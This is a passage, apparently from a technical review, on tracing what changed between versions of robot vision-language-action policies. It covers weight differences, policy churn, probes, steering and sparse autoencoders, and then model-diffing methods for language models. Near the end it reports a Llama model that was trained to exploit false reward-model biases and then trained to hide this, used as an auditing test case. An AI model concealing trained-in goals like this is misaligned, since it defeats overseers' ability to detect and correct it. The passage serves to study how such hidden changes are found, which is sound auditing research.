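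With larger changes, the weights' shares also no longer add up to the total change in grip force. Doubling only a1 adds 4 N, and so does doubling only b1. Doubling both adds 12 N, and the extra 4 N can't be assigned to either weight alone.

Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning*, used simulated robots to show how much this can matter. They built hybrid VLAs by combining weights from before and after reinforcement learning. They focused on the Timestep Modules, a small part of the action expert that signals to the rest of the network how far it has got in turning noise into commands.

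| Success rate | GR00T N1.5 | GR00T N1.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 54.4% | 75.6% |
| New Timestep Modules, old weights elsewhere | 61.3% | 84.8% |
| Old Timestep Modules, new weights elsewhere | 57.9% | 84.6% |
| New version | 90.3% | 85.0% |

In GR00T N1.5, the two partial updates raise the success rate by 6.9 and 3.5 points, while the whole update raises it by 35.9, so most of the improvement needs both parts. In GR00T N1.6, either part alone gives nearly the whole improvement. These are success rates rather than grip forces, but I see no reason why grip should be simpler. There may be no single answer to which weights made the grip firmer.

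### When only a few weights change

Consecutive versions of a policy are probably easier to compare than two networks trained separately. Separately trained networks are hard to compare because a layer with 1,000 units can be arranged in 1,000! equivalent orders. Between consecutive versions, training changes weights in small steps and rarely swaps two units, so an engineer can match the old and new weights one to one. Some updates are also sparse, so most weights stay the same.

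Most evidence for sparse updates comes from language models. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared published models from before and after reinforcement learning and found that between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights had stayed the same. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce given answers, only 6% to 15% of the weights were unchanged. In two cases they repeated the reinforcement learning, updating only the weights that had changed the first time, and the resulting model was almost identical to the one from the first run.

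The changed weights were not gathered in one place, however. They were spread over nearly all layers.

Later researchers dispute why the updates look so sparse. Mukherjee and colleagues counted a weight as unchanged if it had moved by no more than 0.00001. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) object that a fixed threshold is unreliable for weights stored in bfloat16, because the gaps between neighboring values grow with the size of the number. With a relative threshold, they found that 36% to 92% of weights stayed the same after reinforcement learning. When they raised the learning rate, which makes each training step larger, most of the sparsity disappeared. They conclude that rounding hides many small changes.

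In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) found that training computed a change for about 99% of their language models' weights at every step, yet about 99% of the weights had the same bfloat16 value afterwards. The bfloat16 value changes only if the update exceeds roughly 1/256 of the weight's size. For a weight of 0.01, that is about 0.00004, while a typical step moves a weight by about 0.000003. The training software keeps a more precise copy of the weights in which these small steps add up, so the bfloat16 value would change after about 13 steps in the same direction.

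How sparse an update looks therefore depends on the number format and on how many training steps separate the two versions. *Sparsity Curse* also reports that updates become less sparse as reinforcement learning continues.

Rounding doesn't explain which weights change. Zhu and colleagues compared five models that started from the same weights but were trained on different data with different algorithms. The sets of changed weights overlapped more than expected by chance, with a score of about 0.58 in one layer compared with a chance level of 0.43. But *Sparsity Curse* (2026) finds that the updates of different models trained by reinforcement learning do not converge on shared directions. Both findings can be true, because training may change the same weights in different directions.

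The location of the changes also depends on how the network happens to store its computation. Zhu and colleagues rotated some of a model's weights without changing its outputs, and after further training the overlap in the location of the changes disappeared. A list of changed positions therefore partly describes the starting weights.

Oh and colleagues examined π0.5, another VLA, after training on a set of simulated tasks, and did not find the contrast known from language models. After both reinforcement learning and imitation of demonstrations, fewer than 5% of the weights in its attention and feed-forward layers had changed, compared with 70% to 95% in the Timestep Modules. The study used the same fixed threshold that Zhu and colleagues criticize, so the exact percentages may not mean much.

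Sparse differences are useful for distributing updates. Miahi and Belilovsky send only the changed values to the computers that run the model, which cuts an update for a model with seven billion weights from 14 GB to 140 MB. The receiving computer rebuilds the new version exactly. A robot maker could distribute policies in the same way, but a small download could still change the robot's behavior a lot.

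A sparse difference is not easy to read either. If only one percent of 3 billion weights change, that is still 30 million numbers. In the four-weight network, each edit that produces 16 N changes only one weight, but the engineer needs the other three to work out the effect.

### When the change is low-rank

A weight difference can also be simple in another way. The weights of a layer form a matrix, which turns one list of activations into another. *Adaptive Capacity Allocation for Vision Language Action Fine-tuning* (2026) gives the usual form of a low-rank change. If W is the old matrix and x the incoming activations, the new layer computes

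W x + B (A x)

where A and B are much smaller than W. In the simplest case, rank 1, A measures how strongly the input points in one direction, and B adds that amount of one fixed pattern to the output. Two lists of numbers then describe the change to a matrix with millions of entries.

The engineer does not know what the two lists stand for. They refer to the network's internal activations, where a single direction rarely has one clear meaning. If the engineer knew that A responded to contact with an object and B made the gripper close further, the lists would account for the change.

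Oh and colleagues measured how close weight updates were to low-rank by counting the directions that account for 95% of the squared length of the weight difference in a matrix. In the Timestep Modules of π0.5, the count was 6 to 30 after reinforcement learning and 250 to 650 after imitation. Keeping only the top four directions of the reinforcement-learning update in these modules preserved most of the performance.

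The Timestep Modules receive neither the image nor the instruction, so their outputs are the same whatever the robot is holding. A change in these modules could plausibly make the grip firmer on every object. It could also affect boxes and jars differently, because the modules' outputs act on activations that depend on the image.

The low rank of the updates mostly reflected the training procedure, so it is not a sign that the robot learned something simple. Reinforcement learning used only a few fixed stages of the process that turns noise into commands, while ordinary imitation covered all stages. When Oh and colleagues trained by imitation on the same few stages, those updates were low-rank too.

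Their most encouraging result for reading weight differences comes from testing whether the directions of the update are meaningful. They measured the policy's activations during rollouts along the directions in which reinforcement learning had shifted one output of the Timestep Modules. They then trained a simple classifier on these measurements to predict whether a rollout would succeed, and tested it on new tasks. For the old policy, the classifier ranked a successful rollout above a failed one at least 98.6% of the time on four sets of tasks, and 74.2% of the time on a fifth.

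An engineer can use a weight difference to decide where to look. But the classifier needed rollouts with known outcomes, and a classifier for grip would need rollouts with measured forces. The engineer would already know from those measurements that the grip had changed.

Many updates are not low-rank. *On the Efficiency of LoRA Fine-Tuning for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) examined VLAs for industrial tasks after fine-tuning all their weights. Covering 95% of the difference took on average 441 directions per matrix in the action expert's feed-forward layers (about 31% of the maximum possible) and 1,402 in those of the vision-language model (about 47%). *Adaptive Capacity Allocation for Vision Language Action Fine-tuning* similarly finds that moving a VLA to a new robot takes much higher ranks than fine-tuning a language model. When a new version comes from training on additional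 demonstrations, the difference in weights is probably not low-rank.

### Changes that nobody trained for

The firmer grip may have been unintended. A network uses the same weights in every situation, so training on one situation also affects others. In the four-weight network, any edit that raises the force at x = 1 from 10 to 16 N also raises it at x = 0.5 from 5 to 8 N.

Tang and Berseth describe this effect with the sensitivities from the approximation above. To first order, training in one state changes the action in another to the extent that both actions are sensitive to the same weights in the same way. An operator who corrects the grip on a cardboard box will also change the grip on a glass jar if the policy uses much the same weights for both.

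The side effects can be large. When Tcheng and Zhu trained their VLA to carry a bowl higher, they rewarded it on only two tasks. On eight other tasks, the success rate fell from 96% to 24% with the evolutionary search and to 54% with the gradient-based method. Scaling the gradient-based weight difference to 60% of its length brought success on those eight tasks back up to 93%, but reduced the gain in height from 65 to 32 mm. An engineer could scale the difference between two policy versions in the same way and measure the grip at each setting, but this again requires running the policy.

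The best-known measurements of unintended change come from older research on game-playing agents. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, studied agents that play Atari games by estimating the value of each possible action and choosing the highest. For each state s, they measured the change from an old policy π to a new policy π′ as

W(π, π′ | s) = ½ × Σ |π(a | s) − π′(a | s)|

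where π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s, and the sum runs over all actions. For an agent that always takes the highest-valued action, W is 1 if that action has changed and 0 if it hasn't. The average over many states is therefore the share of states in which the agent would now act differently.

In a typical run of DQN, a standard agent of this kind, a single training update changed the chosen action in about 10% of states. When Schaul and colleagues asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates a change of this size would take, the median answer was 1,000. Much of the change served no purpose. In Pong, about 5% of choices still changed with each update after the score had stopped improving.

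They attribute this churn to two conditions that must occur together. Every update to the network can affect all states, and the training is noisy, for instance because each update uses only a few examples. Churn is worse when actions have similar values. If two actions have estimated values of 5.00 and 4.99, a tiny update can reverse their order.

Tang and Berseth later found churn in other algorithms, including some for simulated robots with continuous movements. To reduce it, they take a separate batch of states at each training step and penalize the policy if its outputs for those states have changed since the previous step. This reduced churn and usually improved performance. A robot maker could try the same with recorded grasps as the separate batch, to limit changes to the gripper command. The penalty would also limit intended changes, and it would do little to prevent unintended ones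 for objects missing from the recordings.

These figures come from 2022 and 2024 and from networks much smaller than a VLA, so we cannot assume that 10% of a robot's grasps change with every update. Gripper commands are also continuous, so a small change in output cannot switch the policy from one discrete action to another. If the invented policy's output moves from 0.500 to 0.499, the gripper closes only 0.08 mm further, which adds 0.04 N of grip force.

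Imitation also gives the network fixed targets, while a value-based agent learns partly from its own changing estimates. Schaul and colleagues saw the difference in a small game called Catch. A network trained to copy a fixed optimal policy showed little churn once it had learned the task, but churn stayed high when the policy it copied chose at random between equally good actions. Demonstrations in which operators grip the same box sometimes at 10 N and sometimes at 16 N may be closer to the random case. A policy like AgiBot's also has some of the noise of value-based learning, because a critic helps shape it during the online stage.

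Training by imitation can also be unstable. Block, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*, trained control policies by imitation and tested them repeatedly during training. Single updates barely changed how well the policies predicted the demonstrated actions, but the reward over long runs rose and fell sharply as small differences in the actions built up. Averaging the weights over recent updates was surprisingly effective at reducing these swings. Without averaging, how well a robot's policy works could depend on the exact step at which the maker saves the weights.

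## Where inside a policy is gripping represented?

For each set of observations, every layer of a policy computes intermediate values called activations, which later layers use. An engineer who can't identify the firmer grip from the weights could look for it in the activations. If they knew which activations determine how far the gripper closes, they could give both versions the same image of a glass jar and compare only those activations. The evidence on where such activations are comes from studies of individual robot policies, mostly in simulation.

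### Many quantities in few numbers

A single activation rarely has a clear meaning. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual explanation, superposition. A policy represents far more quantities than a layer has activations, so it spreads each quantity across several activations, each of which mixes several quantities.

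Suppose a layer has only two activations and represents three quantities, each with its own pattern:

| Quantity | First activation | Second activation |
|---|---|---|
| Contact | 1 | 0 |
| Closing | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Lifting | −0.5 | −0.87 |

If the gripper is closing with strength 2 and the other quantities are zero, the activations are −1 and 1.74. Lifting with strength 2 would also set the first activation to −1, so that activation alone can't distinguish closing from lifting. Multiplying each activation by the matching number in the closing row and adding the results recovers the strength of closing: (−1) × (−0.5) + 1.74 × 0.87 ≈ 2. This method is unreliable when several quantities are active at once. If the robot closes and lifts with strength 1 each, the activations are −1 and 0, and the sum is 0.5 instead of 1.

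A linear probe is a sum of this kind whose numbers come from training:

reading = w · h + b

Here h is the list of activations, w holds one number per activation, and b is a constant. To build a probe for the commanded opening, an engineer records the activations and the gripper command at thousands of moments, then adjusts w and b until the probe's readings match the commands. They then check the probe on scenes left out of the fit.

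### From reading to control

A probe that works shows that the opening can be read from the activations. The policy may still not use them, and even if it does, changing them may affect more than the gripper. Suppose two activations, h1 and h2, are both 1 when an object is between the fingers and 0 otherwise, and the rest of the network computes

force = 10 × h1

arm speed = 0.2 × h1

with the force in newtons and the speed in metres per second. A probe can read contact perfectly from h2, but the robot behaves the same whatever the value of h2. Raising h1 from 1 to 1.6 increases the grip from 10 to 16 N, but it also makes the arm 60% faster.

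Real policies contain information that they hardly use. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) trained probes on the late layers of several VLAs to recognise what kind of instruction the robot had received, and the probes were more than 99% accurate. Yet when π0.5 was instructed not to do a task, it did the task anyway in 29 of 30 trials.

Some of what a probe reads doesn't depend on training. Ahmed and colleagues fitted probes to an untrained copy of π0.5, using recordings of a real robot putting a pot and its lid on a stove. Each probe tested for a simple fact, such as whether the robot was holding the pot. In the untrained backbone, a typical probe ranked a moment when the fact was true above one when it was false 87% of the time, because the images and joint readings enter the network with or without training. In the trained backbone, the figure was 99.8%.

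Researchers test whether a policy acts through certain activations by altering them while the network runs and observing the resulting commands, which is called steering. The most drastic form replaces the activations of whole layers. Grant and colleagues recorded the activations of two late layers in π0.5's action expert while a real arm did one task, then inserted the recording while the arm faced another. The arm carried out the recorded task in all 26 trials for one pair of tasks and in 18 of 26 when the tasks were swapped. With random activations of the same size, it carried out the recorded task in 1 of 48 trials.

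They then moved the object 10 to 15 cm from its position in the recording. In all 50 trials the gripper still closed at the old position, either on the wrong block or on nothing. The late activations of the action expert are therefore enough to make the gripper close, whether or not there is something to hold. But because the recording replaced all the activations in those layers, the test can't show which of them concern the gripper.

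### Flipping the gripper command

*A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) narrows down where gripping is represented in MolmoBot, a VLA that the researchers ran in simulated houses. Its backbone and its action expert have 36 layers each. Every layer of the action expert reads from the backbone layer at the same depth, but the backbone gets no input from the action expert.

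The researchers looked for small changes to the activations that would make an open gripper close, or a closed one open, while the arm stayed still. They took moments shortly before and after the robot had a stable grasp, from 304 runs. To the activations in layer 32 of the action expert they added an edit δ, a list of 768 numbers. With the policy's weights fixed, a gradient-based search adjusted δ over 1,000 steps to minimise

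loss = (gripper − target)² + 300 × (arm − current position)² + 3000 × (arm − previous arm command)² + 0.0001 × |δ|²

where "gripper" and "arm" stand for the policy's commands, and the first three terms are averages over the chunk. The target is 1 for closing and −1 for opening. The second term keeps the arm where it is, the third keeps its commands smooth, and the fourth keeps the edit small. An edit counts as successful if the average gripper command in the chunk ends up with the right sign.

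The researchers computed the commands that resulted from 1,666 edits but never carried out those commands, so the study doesn't show what would have happened to an object in the gripper.

The first principal component of the edits, the direction along which they vary most, accounts for about 70% of their variance. A probe that uses only this direction predicts the commanded gripper state nearly as well as one that uses all 768 activations. Some of the 70% is expected, because edits that close the gripper should point in roughly the opposite direction to edits that open it. The edits had only two targets, open and closed, so they can't show how the network distinguishes a command of 40 mm from one of 28 mm.

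The direction affects the arm as well as the gripper. An edit restricted to it still flips the gripper command but disturbs the arm more than the full edit does, and removing the extra disturbance takes several more components.

The researchers repeated the analysis on DROID, a collection of recordings from real robots, with MolmoBot, π0.5 and MolmoAct2. The first component accounted for 31% of the variance in MolmoAct2 and 59% in π0.5, with MolmoBot in between. In MolmoAct2 and π0.5, edits along the first component alone flipped the gripper command in 94% to 96% of attempts, but they also threw the arm commands off by 2.4 to 4.3 times as much as the full edits did. An engineer who used this direction to loosen the new version's grip would probably also change how the arm moves.

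In MolmoBot's backbone, a probe accounts for 86% of the variation in the commanded gripper opening by layer 20, and the opening remains easy to read in deeper layers. But the share of edits that flip the gripper falls with depth, and by layer 28 they work no better than a control edit. This test was small, with 29 usable edits per layer. A plausible reason is that a change at layer 28 can reach only the last few layers of the action expert, where the gripper command may already be largely settled. Someone comparing two versions of a policy could therefore find a clear difference in a late backbone layer that has no effect on the grip.

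### Beliefs and commands

The study distinguishes activations that hold a command from activations that hold the policy's estimate of the current state, such as the wrist angle. It calls this estimate a belief. The researchers edited the activations in layer 9 of the action expert to represent a different wrist angle. For each degree they added, the next commands turned the wrist about 0.33 degrees in the opposite direction, as if to correct an error. When they kept the edit in place at every step, the wrist turned the opposite way by 1.0 to 1.3 times the added angle.

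A policy that reads the motor current could represent both an estimate of its grip force and a command to close the gripper. If an engineer raised the estimate from 10 to 16 N, the policy would probably loosen its grip, whereas strengthening the command would tighten it. A new version that grips at 16 N may have a stronger command, or it may underestimate how hard it is pressing. The engineer would have to look at different activations in each case.

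The wrist and gripper results are less comparable than they appear, because the researchers constructed the two edits differently. They built the wrist edit from how activations vary with the angle, and the gripper edit by working backwards from the desired command, so the gripper edit will change the command whenever the method succeeds.

Another test shows that a gripper command can arise indirectly, from whether the arm appears to have stopped. MolmoBot normally receives two images from each camera, the current one and one from eight steps earlier. The researchers replaced the earlier image with a copy of the current one, so that the arm appeared to have stopped. This raised the share of upcoming steps with a command to close by 43 percentage points while the robot was reaching for an object. The share fell by 68 points while the robot was placing an object and didn't change during transport.

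The researchers suspect that the arm usually stops in the demonstrations when the gripper opens or closes, so the policy learned to treat a pause as a cue to move the gripper. If so, an update that only makes the arm pause more could change when the gripper closes. An engineer who looked only at activations related to the gripper would find the effect but not its cause.

### Finding features without labels

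A probe finds only what someone has thought to label. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations x as a sum of learned directions, called features:

x̂ = b + Σ αᵢ × uᵢ

Here uᵢ is the direction of feature i, αᵢ ≥ 0 is its strength at that moment, and b is a constant. Ahmed and colleagues train their SAEs to minimise

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ × Σ αᵢ

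The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction x̂. The second penalises the total strength of the features, so that only a few are active at a time. A larger λ leaves fewer active.

In the layer with two activations above, the values −1 and 1.74 represent closing with strength 2. Because the three patterns add up to zero, strengths of 1 for contact, 3 for closing and 1 for lifting would give exactly the same activations. The strengths add up to 2 in the first description and 5 in the second, so training favours the first. In OpenVLA, a VLA with seven billion weights, Ahmed and colleagues described a layer of 4,096 activations with 16,384 features, roughly 50 of which were active at a time.

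A small reconstruction error doesn't guarantee that the features include the information the robot needs. Grant and colleagues tested this by replacing the original activations with the reconstruction while the policy ran. π0.5 processes 50 positions in parallel, one for each command in the chunk. When they averaged the activations over these positions before applying the SAE, success on LIBERO fell from 89.9% to 3.3%, although the SAE's normalised error was at most 0.05. They explain that the average no longer distinguishes between approaching an object, handling it and finishing the task.

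A chunk for the invented gripper shows what averaging can destroy. If half the commands are 80 mm and the other half 40 mm, their average is 60 mm, exactly the width of the object. A gripper that followed the average would touch the object without pressing on it. (Grant and colleagues averaged activations and not commands, so this is only an analogy.)

The size of the problem depends on the policy and on how the reconstruction enters the network. In a further comparison of five VLAs, averaging made little difference to two and improved one other. On OpenVLA-OFT, a variant of OpenVLA with continuous outputs, success fell from 80% to 7%, but inserting the reconstruction by another method, residual write-back, prevented the collapse.

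Reconstruction can also fail without averaging. Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, trained SAEs on the activations at each position separately. In layer 16 of OpenVLA, the reconstruction captured 99.9% of the variance, yet the success rate fell from 68% to zero. OpenVLA chooses each component of a movement from 256 possible values, so a small error can change the choice, and the errors add up as the robot moves. The failed runs typically ended with the arm almost still. π0.5 outputs continuous commands, and its success rate stayed above 95% in every layer they tested.

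A description of a network can therefore seem accurate but leave out what matters for control. If the gripper opening accounted for 1% of the variance in a layer, an SAE could ignore it and still capture the other 99%. Before using the SAE's features to look for what made the grip firmer, an engineer would have to check that the robot still grips with 10 N when the old version runs on the reconstructed activations.

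### What happens when a feature changes

Jin and colleagues also tested which features a policy depends on. They identified recurring events, such as approaching or releasing an object, from turning points in the arm's path, then ranked features by how sharply their strength changed around these events. While the robot worked in simulation, they multiplied the strength of one feature at a time by a factor. A factor of 0 removes the feature, and a factor above 1 strengthens it. They added only the resulting change to the activations, which preserved the information that the SAE did not capture.

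In OpenVLA, removing one of the top-ranked features lowered success by 19.2 percentage points on average, while removing a randomly chosen one made almost no difference. In π0.5, removing a single feature from the backbone lowered success by at most 2.8 points, but removing one of the top-ranked features from the action expert lowered it from 96.4% to between 0 and 15.2%, depending on the layer and the ranking.

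So the policy clearly uses these features, but we can learn little about what a feature represents from a robot that can no longer do anything. In both policies, disrupting features selected for one task hurt performance on other tasks almost as much. Jin and colleagues conclude that many of these features are involved in movements that the tasks share.

Removing a feature can also have no effect even if the policy uses the information it carries. Grant and colleagues found no effect in 28% to 92% of their combinations of concept and task, which fits with several features carrying the same information. If switching off a "closing" feature leaves the grip unchanged, another feature may be providing the same information.

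Moderate changes can be more informative. When Jin and colleagues made one feature in π0.5's action expert 1.5 times as strong, the robot lifted a bowl 6.1 cm higher and succeeded in all 30 trials. On another task, changing a different feature raised the lift by 7.2 cm, and the robot succeeded in all 20 trials. Changing a feature can thus alter how a robot does a task without making it fail, and a firmer grip could come about in the same way. However, one of these two features came from a random sample, and Jin and colleagues consider it an open problem to work out which feature to change, and how strong to make it, to get a desired effect.

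### General or memorised?

Features are most useful for predicting the grip on a jar if they mean the same thing across objects. For example, a feature that is active whenever the gripper squeezes something rigid could help, unlike one that is active only in a few recordings of one cardboard box.

Robotics researchers disagree about how common general features are. According to Ahmed and colleagues, Swann and colleagues (2026) found that most SAE features in π0.5 and OpenVLA are memorised, responding only to a narrow set of episodes or scenes. They classed at most one in ten features as general, and in OpenVLA fewer than one in 200. Ahmed and colleagues blame the method, because Swann and colleagues averaged all positions before fitting the SAE, and people inspected the episodes in which the features were active and then named them.

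In their own method, MIND, Ahmed and colleagues fit the SAE at each position separately and assign names by a fixed rule. They start from a list of facts, such as "the bowl is grasped" or "the gripper closes next". A feature can take the name of a fact if it passes two tests:

precision = share of the feature's active moments at which the fact is true ≥ 90%

recall = share of the fact's moments at which the feature is active ≥ 5%

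The name must then pass the same tests on episodes that were not used to choose it. In OpenVLA, some names also passed on a task that was not in the SAE's training data. When Ahmed and colleagues applied the rule to single neurons or random directions in OpenVLA, no name passed.

The threshold for recall is low. If the gripper closes at 1,000 recorded moments, a feature that is active at 50 of them and at 5 other moments qualifies for the label "the gripper closes next". The feature would be inactive at the remaining 950, so an engineer couldn't use it alone to detect every closing.

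The two groups may disagree less than they seem to. In OpenVLA, between 15 and 31 features named for an upcoming action kept that name when tested from new starting positions, as did between 13 and 28 named for a state. The two highest figures add up to less than 0.4% of the 16,384 features, which is consistent with fewer than one in 200 being general. The comparison is rough, because a feature can be general without matching any fact on the list. For π0.5, Ahmed and colleagues' view has more support, because their failure detector uses 4,425 named features, although these cover only 31 concepts.

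Ahmed and colleagues fitted two SAEs to the same OpenVLA activations from different random starts, and only 81% to 83% of the named features appeared in both. So if an engineer fits a separate SAE to each policy version and finds a grip feature in only one, the difference may come from the SAE fitting and not from a change in the policy.

They also tested whether the named features affect a policy's actions, by fixing a feature at 1.5 times its highest recorded strength. In OpenVLA, they tried this on 14 arm movements and no gripper commands. It worked for 12 of the 14, raising the share of steps in the named direction from at most 25% to at least 92%.

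In π0.5, the arm moved along the named axis but in the wrong direction. Strengthening the feature for movement in the positive x direction lowered the share of steps with that movement from 36% to 6%. Ahmed and colleagues compared several features and probes with the change in activations that would most increase the command. For closing the gripper, as for the arm movements they examined, the directions that best predicted the command pointed slightly against that change. A feature that reliably indicates that the gripper is about to close could therefore work against closing when amplified.

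This resembles the correction in MolmoBot's wrist, though the cause may differ. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the π0.5 result to how the model encodes its decisions, because probes trained with labels also pointed the wrong way.

MIND also uses the named features to explain failures. When a gripper closes short of a bowl, the active features may suggest that the policy selected the closing action before it represented the bowl as within reach. An engineer would want a similar kind of explanation for a firmer grip. So far the explanations are often wrong. A language model wrote them from the record of active features, and with OpenVLA it named the right type of failure in 15 of 48 cases, about as often as a simple mechanical rule did.

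### Opening, closing and force

None of these four studies measures how hard a gripper presses. The MolmoBot study edits commands to open or close, and labels contact only by whether the simulator's contact force is above zero. Ahmed and colleagues distinguish an open, a half-closed and a closed hand on their real robot. Jin and colleagues leave contact and force to future work. They detect events from the arm's path, so a gripper that squeezed harder without changing that path would produce no new event. The old and new versions of the invented gripper would look the same in most of these measurements, because both close on the object, touch it and lift it.

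If a policy uses only images and joint readings, the force on a rigid object can't be found in its activations, because that force doesn't affect the input. The engineer would have to look for the commanded gripper opening instead. It is easy to read from the last layers, which directly produce the output, but replay already provides the same number. Unlike replay, earlier layers could show which properties of the object and the scene the opening depends on.

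An engineer could adapt the existing methods by fitting a probe to the commanded opening only during holds, so that it has to distinguish 40 mm from 28 mm rather than just open from closed. They could also search for edits as in *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models*, with a target of 28 mm instead of a closed gripper, and measure the force when the robot carries out the altered commands.

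The probe would need examples of both light and firm grips. MolmoBot's backbone represents the distance to an object along two almost perpendicular directions, one for distances above about 15 cm and one for shorter distances. If a policy similarly represents light and firm grips along different directions, a probe fitted only to the old version's 10 N grips could miss the change to 16 N.

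## What does comparing two versions recover in language models?

Model diffing is the search for what training changed between two versions of a network. Most of the methods come from work on language models, where they are also easiest to test. A researcher can plant a known change, for example by training a model on false facts about baking, and then check whether a method finds it. Because the model's outputs are words, researchers can often express a method's findings in words too. A method that fails under these conditions probably won't work better on a robot policy, and even success may depend on them.

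Researchers know the right answer in advance only when they plant the change. When they compare two released models, they can check whether a reported difference is real, but they can't tell how many other differences the method missed.

### Averaging differences on unrelated text

A simple way to compare the insides of two versions is to give both the same text and subtract the old activations from the new ones. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, do this for 10,000 random web texts and average the results:

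δⱼ = average of (new activations − old activations) at token j

The comparison uses the first five tokens (words or parts of words) of each text and the activations in the middle layer.

Averaging the differences between the two versions' activations over several texts removes whatever depends on the particular text. Suppose a layer has two activations, and the new version's differ from the old version's by (0.5, 2.1), (−0.6, 1.9) and (0.1, 2.0) on three texts. The average difference is (0, 2.0). The differences in the first activation cancel out, while the second activation is about 2 higher in the new version on every text.

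Minder and colleagues turn the average, a list of numbers, into words in two ways. With a technique called Patchscope, they insert a multiple of δ into the model while it processes a prompt of repeated tokens, and record which tokens it predicts next. They also steer the new version by adding a multiple of δ at every token while it answers 20 everyday requests. In one example, training only on lists of numbers had given a model a preference for cats. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the steered model wrote about coffee for cat lovers.

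The researchers tested 33 models with planted changes, built on seven language models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Twenty had learned false facts, six gave harmful advice on medicine, sport or money, six played a game in which they hid a word, and one preferred cats. Between 20% and 80% of the top 20 Patchscope tokens were related to the planted change, depending on the model and the type of change.

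To test whether this helps an investigator, they gave the tokens and the steered answers to an agent based on GPT-5. The agent could also question both versions, and then had to describe what the new version had learned. A second language model graded the description from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 usually meant the agent had found the broad topic, and higher grades required specific details.

| What the agent received | Questions allowed | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
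|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

Minder and colleagues describe the agent as over 30 times better at identifying details. That ratio compares 30% with 1%, so a few more lucky guesses by the other agent would change it a lot. More impressively, an agent with the activation differences did better without asking any questions than the other agent did with 50. The exception was the word game, where the agents with ordinary answers also did very well because the models openly talked about the game.

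### Why narrow training leaves a trace

Surprisingly, a model trained on false baking facts shows signs of that training even when it processes a random web page. Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. Every training document is about the same subject, so the model can reduce its errors by always favoring that subject.

They tested this by undoing the shift. In the new version, they replaced the part of the activations that lies along δ with the corresponding part from the old version:

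edited activations = P × old activations + (I − P) × new activations

P keeps only the component along δ, and I − P keeps the rest. In the example with two activations, δ points along the second, so the edit restores the second activation's old value and leaves the first unchanged.

On the documents with the false facts, the edit made all three tested models worse at predicting the next token, so the shift had been useful there. On ordinary web text, the edit improved the Qwen and Llama models' predictions, as one would expect if the shift came from overfitting. The Gemma model became slightly worse on web text, but no more than when the researchers edited it along unrelated directions, so its result is weak evidence either way.

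If overfitting is the cause, adding other text to the training data should weaken the traces. Minder and colleagues trained models on 40,000 documents with false facts and varying amounts of web text. Even 4,000 web texts weakened the traces considerably. With 40,000, none of the agents averaged a grade above 2, and with 80,000, steering revealed little more than the models' ordinary answers did.

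The added text also made the models learn the false facts less well, so some of the traces may have faded because there was less change to find. This was clearest in the Llama model, where the traces disappeared with the first 4,000 web texts. The Qwen and Gemma models kept more of the false facts while their traces weakened, which suggests that mixed training can hide a change that is still there.

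Many real updates are broad. Minder and colleagues found minimal traces or none when they compared models before and after general chat training, which covers many kinds of requests. Models adapted to a whole subject area showed stronger traces than these, but weaker ones than narrowly trained models. A narrow final stage of training is still detectable when the comparison also includes a large broad change. In one test, they compared models trained on false facts with versions from before chat training, so the difference also included all of the chat training. The agent identified the false facts about as well as it had without that added difference.

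They conclude that many planted changes are unrealistically easy to find. A method's success on them is weak evidence of how it would do on an ordinary update with many kinds of training data.

### Small shifts in the scores

A method called Diff Mining does better on mixed training data. It uses the model's output, but at a point before the model has chosen a word. At every step, a language model gives each token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, subtract the scores:

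Δ(v) = new logit of token v − old logit of token v

Comparing the two versions' logits can detect changes that someone reading the model's answers would miss. If the probability of "chocolate" rises from one in a million to one in 100,000, the word will still almost never appear, but its logit will rise by about 2.3, the natural logarithm of 10, if the other logits barely change.

With the recommended settings, Diff Mining uses the first 30 positions in each of 1,000 web texts, which gives 30,000 contexts. For each context, it lists the 100 tokens whose logits rose most. It then counts how often each token appears on these lists and returns the 100 most frequent. Vocabularies typically contain at least 100,000 tokens, so a token picked at random would be on at most about 0.1% of the lists.

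Kocher and colleagues compared Diff Mining with activation differences on a Qwen model that had learned false baking facts. Diff Mining found more relevant tokens for every mixture of baking documents and web texts they tried, up to two web texts per baking document, and an agent given its tokens also received better grades. The margin may be smaller in general, because they tested only one model family and turned the activation differences into words with a weaker technique than Patchscope.

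The hardest test in the Diff Mining paper used a version of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights. Other researchers had taught it 52 false claims about which answers reward models score highly, then trained it further to hide this. Reward models are networks that score answers during training. One of the claims was that they give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. Diff Mining returned tokens related to at least a third of the 52 claims, and "chocolate" appeared on 12.5% of its token lists.

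Kocher and colleagues already had the list of claims when they matched tokens to it. Someone without that list might not think of recipes on seeing "chocolate", and tokens such as "math" or "population" are even less informative. The results also included "for" and "in". An investigator can use the tokens to decide where to look first, but still needs experiments to work out what the model does with chocolate.

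The results also depend on the text used. When Kocher and colleagues ran the method on multilingual text, color words stood out, which matched a claim that reward models prefer Spanish answers containing a color word. On school mathematics problems, the method returned "odds", which matched a claim about how to write probabilities. A change that applies only in certain situations may therefore be easier to find in text that resembles them.

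Diff Mining can also separate several changes. Kocher and colleagues arrange the largest increases in a table M, with one row per context and one column per token, and approximate it by the product of two smaller tables without negative numbers:

M ≈ W × H

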